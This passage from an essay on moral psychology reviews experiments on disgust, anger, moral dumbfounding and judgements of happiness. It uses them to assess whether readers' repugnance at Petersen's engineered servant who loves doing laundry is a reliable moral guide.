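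Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in eleven studies. Participants found the bitter drink disgusting, rating it 5.84 out of 7 for disgustingness. But on a scale from 0 to 100, the average wrongness rating was 70.65 after the bitter drink, 68.94 after water and 71.29 after the fruit punch. Among participants who hadn't guessed what the experiment was about, the bitter drink did lead to harsher ratings than water, but so did the punch, by almost the same amount. Ghelfi and colleagues suggest that any effect might come from drinking something with a flavour.

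A newer review, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), gives a different impression, with an average effect of 0.40 across 101 studies. However, 40 of these were of people who are easily disgusted by temperament, and most studies of temperament can't show whether disgust causes harsher moral judgements. The other 61, in which the disgust was temporary, averaged 0.30. The review included only peer-reviewed papers, which leaves out unpublished studies that found no effect, and it included the 2011 drinks experiment but not its much larger replication.

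| Comparison | Size | Effect (*d* or a close equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| Landy and Goodwin, all experiments | 50 experiments | 0.11 |
| Landy and Goodwin, published only, after correction | 31 experiments | −0.01 |
| Original drinks experiment, bitter against water | 57 people, three drinks | 1.09 |
| Ghelfi and colleagues, bitter against water | 1,137 people, three drinks | About 0.10, from their test statistics |
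| Ghelfi and colleagues, bitter against sweet | The same 1,137 people | About −0.05, from their test statistics |
| Salvo and colleagues, temporary disgust | 61 studies, 7,032 people | 0.30 |

Other kinds of unpleasantness may affect moral judgements as much as disgust does. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, asked 77 students to judge various acts while holding a gloved hand in lukewarm water, ice water or a bucket of soup, beans and fried gluten that they believed was vomit. For moderate offences, such as lying to a good friend, the average rating on a scale from 0 to 7 was 3.42 with lukewarm water, 3.62 with the supposed vomit and 4.08 with ice water. The ice water made people more uncomfortable than the supposed vomit made them disgusted, so the strength of the feeling may have mattered more than its kind. In a second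 experiment, disgust seemed to have a more specific effect. Students with a hand in the supposed vomit recommended harsher punishments for offences against purity than for other offences, while those with a hand in ice water did the opposite.

### What a bad taste can't test

Readers' repugnance at the laundry-lover is a response to the story, whereas the experiments with drinks and sprays test only the effects of disgust that comes from somewhere else. The experiments do count against one crude debunking argument, which holds that our moral verdicts depend on whether we feel sick. Someone who reads Petersen while seasick will probably reach much the same verdict as someone who feels well.

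Repugnance at the story may still be a poor guide. A reader whose judgement isn't affected by an unpleasant taste could still respond to something irrelevant in the case, such as whether the servant is made of flesh or metal.

Salvo and colleagues found tentative evidence that the target of the disgust matters. In 12 studies where the disgust was directed at other people, it was associated with harsher judgements of other people, with an effect of 0.68. In eight studies where the disgust had no particular target, the effect was −0.03. The difference was no longer statistically clear once they removed the most extreme results. But repugnance at an arrangement has a target, so it may well influence a verdict more than the taste of a drink does.

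The influence could also run the other way, with people first judging that something is wrong and then feeling disgusted by it. Salvo and colleagues combined 78 studies of whether moral offences make people feel disgust and found an average effect of 0.55. If readers feel repugnance at the laundry-lover's creation because they already think it wrong, the debunking argument fails at its first premise, that the belief comes from the repugnance. But the repugnance wouldn't be further evidence that the creation is wrong, because citing it would count the same opinion twice.

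Temperament also makes some difference. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined results from 72,443 people and found that those who are easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgements. The correlation was 0.23, so sensitivity to disgust accounts for about 5% of the variation in how harshly people judge. According to *Re-evaluating moral disgust* (2017), this is part of a broader pattern in which people who are sensitive to many kinds of feeling make more extreme judgements of many kinds. Some readers may therefore find the laundry-lover more repugnant than others do partly because they are more easily disgusted.

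### Anger and disgust

Kass and Nussbaum argue about whether disgust is wise, but people who condemn an act may be mostly angry. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, Kayyal, Pochedly and colleagues (2015) gave each of 400 people one of 40 short stories and asked how it made them feel and how good or bad the main character's action was. Condemnation correlated with anger at 0.53 and with disgust at 0.46. Since many people felt both, the researchers also calculated each correlation with the other emotion held constant. It was 0.36 for anger and 0.22 for disgust.

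They next asked 90 students to choose the one word that best described their reaction to each of 22 stories. Disgust was common when a story involved sex, blood, vomit or some other possible source of infection, and rare otherwise, whether or not anyone had done wrong. Across the stories, disgust and immorality were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). Kayyal and colleagues think people often call an immoral act disgusting much as they might say it stinks, to express anger or dislike.

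In *CAD or MAD?*, Royzman, Atanasov and colleagues (2014) tested reactions to offences against religious purity, which an earlier theory had linked specifically with disgust. They found that acts of sacrilege mainly provoked anger when nothing in the story suggested infection. According to Olatunji and colleagues, the participants showed little sign of nausea or lost appetite but a strong desire to retaliate. *Beyond Purity*, however, argues that people also feel moral disgust towards someone of bad character.

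These findings affect which cases we should trust. Clean linen isn't infectious, so people who call the laundry-lover's creation disgusting may really be angry with her makers. Nussbaum's objections to disgust would then mostly not apply to them, though they would still have to say what harm the makers had done. Petersen's sewage worker and the animal that offers diners its shoulder are worse test cases, because sewage and raw flesh can disgust people who see nothing wrong with the arrangement.

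Consent seems to affect anger and disgust differently. In a series of experiments published in 2015, Pascale Sophie Russell and Jared Piazza varied whether a person had consented to an abnormal sexual act. Participants were angry at the injustice when the person had not consented, and consent removed much of the reason for that anger. Their disgust depended more on whether someone had willingly taken part, so they could be disgusted by the person who consented.

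If people react to servitude as they do to sex, giving a servant the wish to serve would make observers less angry on her behalf but leave them disgusted with her. Similarly, the Savage's pity for the Deltas turns to hatred when they don't respond to his offer of freedom. Such an observer might sincerely say that the arrangement revolts him, even though he mainly objects to the servant.

Finding a person disgusting can also make people think worse of his character. Laurent and Li (2024), in *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral*, told 275 people about John, who either shoplifted or masturbated in a shop's toilet cubicle. Some read that he liked to snack on crisps, and others that he snacked on dead skin from his feet. The second group thought John more immoral (*d* = 0.51), but didn't judge what he had done in the shop to be significantly worse.

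In another of their experiments, with 238 students, one man had habits such as enjoying the smell of faeces and another had habits that were merely odd. Even when both men bought dinner for a penniless stranger and ate with him, the students thought the first man less moral than the second (*d* = 0.43). Petersen's sewage workers like the smell of sewage because someone designed them to. People might think worse of them for it, however kind they were, and then mistake that reaction for an insight into whether anyone should have made them.

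### Condemning without a reason

Some people go on condemning an act after they have run out of reasons, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding. The most famous example is his story about a brother and sister who have loving, consensual sex. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022) describes how the interviewer answered each objection until people had none left. If someone said that the children might have deformities, for instance, the interviewer pointed out that the couple had used contraception. Haidt concluded that the reasons had never driven the judgement.

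Kass also uses incest as an example, but to show that repugnance can be wiser than argument. Both conclusions require that people accept the story as told. In 2015, Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman asked participants whether they did, and many did not believe that the siblings would be unharmed. Others objected to incest on principle, which is a reason even if it doesn't appeal to harm. After excluding both groups, the researchers found hardly anyone who condemned the couple without a reason.

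Beliefs about harm also seem to matter more than disgust in two earlier studies that Landy and Goodwin describe. In one, participants decided whether someone should commit incest to prevent a serious harm. Their answers depended more on which choice they thought would do the least harm than on how disgusted they felt. In the other, people judged a dinner guest who spat into a napkin. Their view of whether this was wrong depended more on whether they believed it affected someone badly than on how disgusting they found it.

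An experimenter can easily overlook a harm that participants believe in. Gray and colleagues recall interviews in which the anthropologist Richard Shweder asked people about a son who ate chicken soon after his father's death. His Chicago participants didn't condemn the son, but Brahmins in India did. They thought eating the chicken would harm the father terribly by keeping his soul from the afterlife.

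Readers may likewise refuse to believe that the laundry-lover is content. Slaveholders often claimed that the people they owned were happy, so readers have good reason to be suspicious of another happy servant. They may suspect that she is hiding her misery, or that her love of laundry will eventually wear off. Or they may believe she is content but doubt that any family would really leave the door unlocked.

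If that is why she recoils, her repugnance is poor evidence about the laundry-lover Petersen describes, because she is reacting to a different, unhappier person. It might still be quite good evidence about what would happen if a company sold such servants. We should take it seriously when deciding whether to license the company, but less so when arguing with Petersen about whether contented service would be wrong in itself.

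Not every dumbfounded reader disbelieves the story. Someone might accept every detail and say only that you shouldn't make a person to be useful to you. She has given a reason, but an interviewer who keeps asking what harm it does would record her as having none. Bales's argument starts from much the same objection.

### Who counts as truly happy

A reader who says the laundry-lover isn't really happy may still accept that she feels good. In 2017, Jonathan Phillips and colleagues published five studies of what people ordinarily mean by happiness. They described characters who felt good most of the time, seldom felt bad and were satisfied with their lives. Some of the characters lived morally good lives and others morally bad ones. Participants were less willing to call the immoral characters happy. So were academics, including some who study happiness and usually define it only by how people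 feel.

Phillips and colleagues tested whether participants doubted that the immoral characters felt so good, and found that such doubts couldn't explain the result. They concluded that morality is part of the ordinary idea of happiness. This fits objective list theories better than hedonism, though how people use a word doesn't show which theory of welfare is true.

This creates a risk of arguing in a circle. Suppose someone doesn't count the laundry-lover as truly happy because he thinks it was wrong to make her, and then argues that making her was wrong because she isn't truly happy. He can avoid this by putting his point in terms that don't assume making her was wrong, for example by saying that she has no close friends or is bored by four o'clock.

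We can't be sure that people would judge the laundry-lover as they judged the characters in these studies, because those characters were living badly themselves. She does nothing wrong by ironing shirts, and if anyone did wrong, it was her makers. People might be willing to call the victim of a wrong happy. Most of us would say that a kidnapped child who grows up contented is happy, whatever we think of the kidnapper.

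Many people also judge a strange life by imagining themselves moving into it. Nozick asked readers to do this when he asked whether they would plug into an experience machine. People usually refuse, which seems to show that we care about more than pleasant experiences. In a study published in 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine by mistake, and could either stay or return to their real life.

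When he told them nothing about their real life, only about half chose to leave, though nearly everyone should have if reality mattered to them above all. About half also stayed when told they were really rich artists in Monaco, and nearly nine in ten stayed when told their real life was in a high-security prison. Some of the reluctance to enter the machine therefore looks like attachment to the life one already has. That attachment can't be the whole explanation, since about half were willing to give up everything they knew for a reality they knew nothing about. The participants were also students answering a question about a situation nobody has been in.

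A reader who thinks "I would hate to spend my life folding towels" may be showing the same attachment. She is imagining giving up her own friends and work, but the laundry-lover never had to give those up. The laundry-lover would be just as reluctant to give up the towels for the reader's job. Neither reaction is much evidence about which life is better, and the reader's doesn't deserve more weight just because it is the one she can feel.

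### The minds of those we use

People who feel no repugnance can make a different error. In 2012, Brock Bastian and colleagues published three studies of how people think about the minds of animals they eat. In the first, people attributed fewer mental capacities to animals they considered suitable as food. This alone is weak evidence of error, because people might have chosen to eat the animals with simpler minds.

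The other two are harder to explain that way, because the animals stayed the same. Meat-eaters thought a sheep or a cow had less of a mind when they had just read that it would be slaughtered for meat than when they had read that it would go on grazing. People who expected to eat meat in a few minutes also attributed less mind to the animal than people who expected to eat fruit, and the meat-eaters who attributed less mind to it felt less bad about the meal.

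People who want their laundry done have a similar reason to think that the servant who does it has little inner life. If they could persuade themselves that she isn't someone who can be wronged, they wouldn't need to defend the arrangement. Petersen's readers can't easily do this, because he stipulates that she is a full person. But a family that had to decide for itself what she was could persuade itself without noticing, and would then be sincerely untroubled.

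The calm of people who think an engineered servant can't feel much would be no better a guide than someone else's nausea, and their mistake might do more harm. If an observer wrongly recoils from a servant designed to love laundry, perhaps nobody will make her, but a family that wrongly decides she can't feel much may leave her in a freezing laundry room without concern. The studies of animals don't show that everyone who accepts contented servants is making this mistake, and Petersen, who insists that the servants have claims against us, clearly isn't. But the studies do give us a reason to ask what someone believes about a servant's mind before we take comfort from his being at ease.

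### Asking about the laundry-lover

An experiment on contented servants would need to measure several of these things separately. Researchers could give half their participants Petersen's story and the other half a story about a woman with the same home, friends and wages who came to love laundry by chance. They could ask whether she feels good, whether that will last, and whether anyone is harming her, without using the word "happy". They could ask separately how angry participants were, and with whom, and whether they felt queasy. Their last question would be whether it was wrong to bring her into the world.

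If participants condemned the engineered woman's makers only when they doubted she was content, most of the repugnance would be a response to suspected misery, and Petersen would have less to explain. If participants who believed she was content condemned her makers just as often, disbelief couldn't explain the repugnance. If participants felt just as uneasy about the woman who loved laundry by chance, they would be reacting to her or to her job, since nobody designed her.
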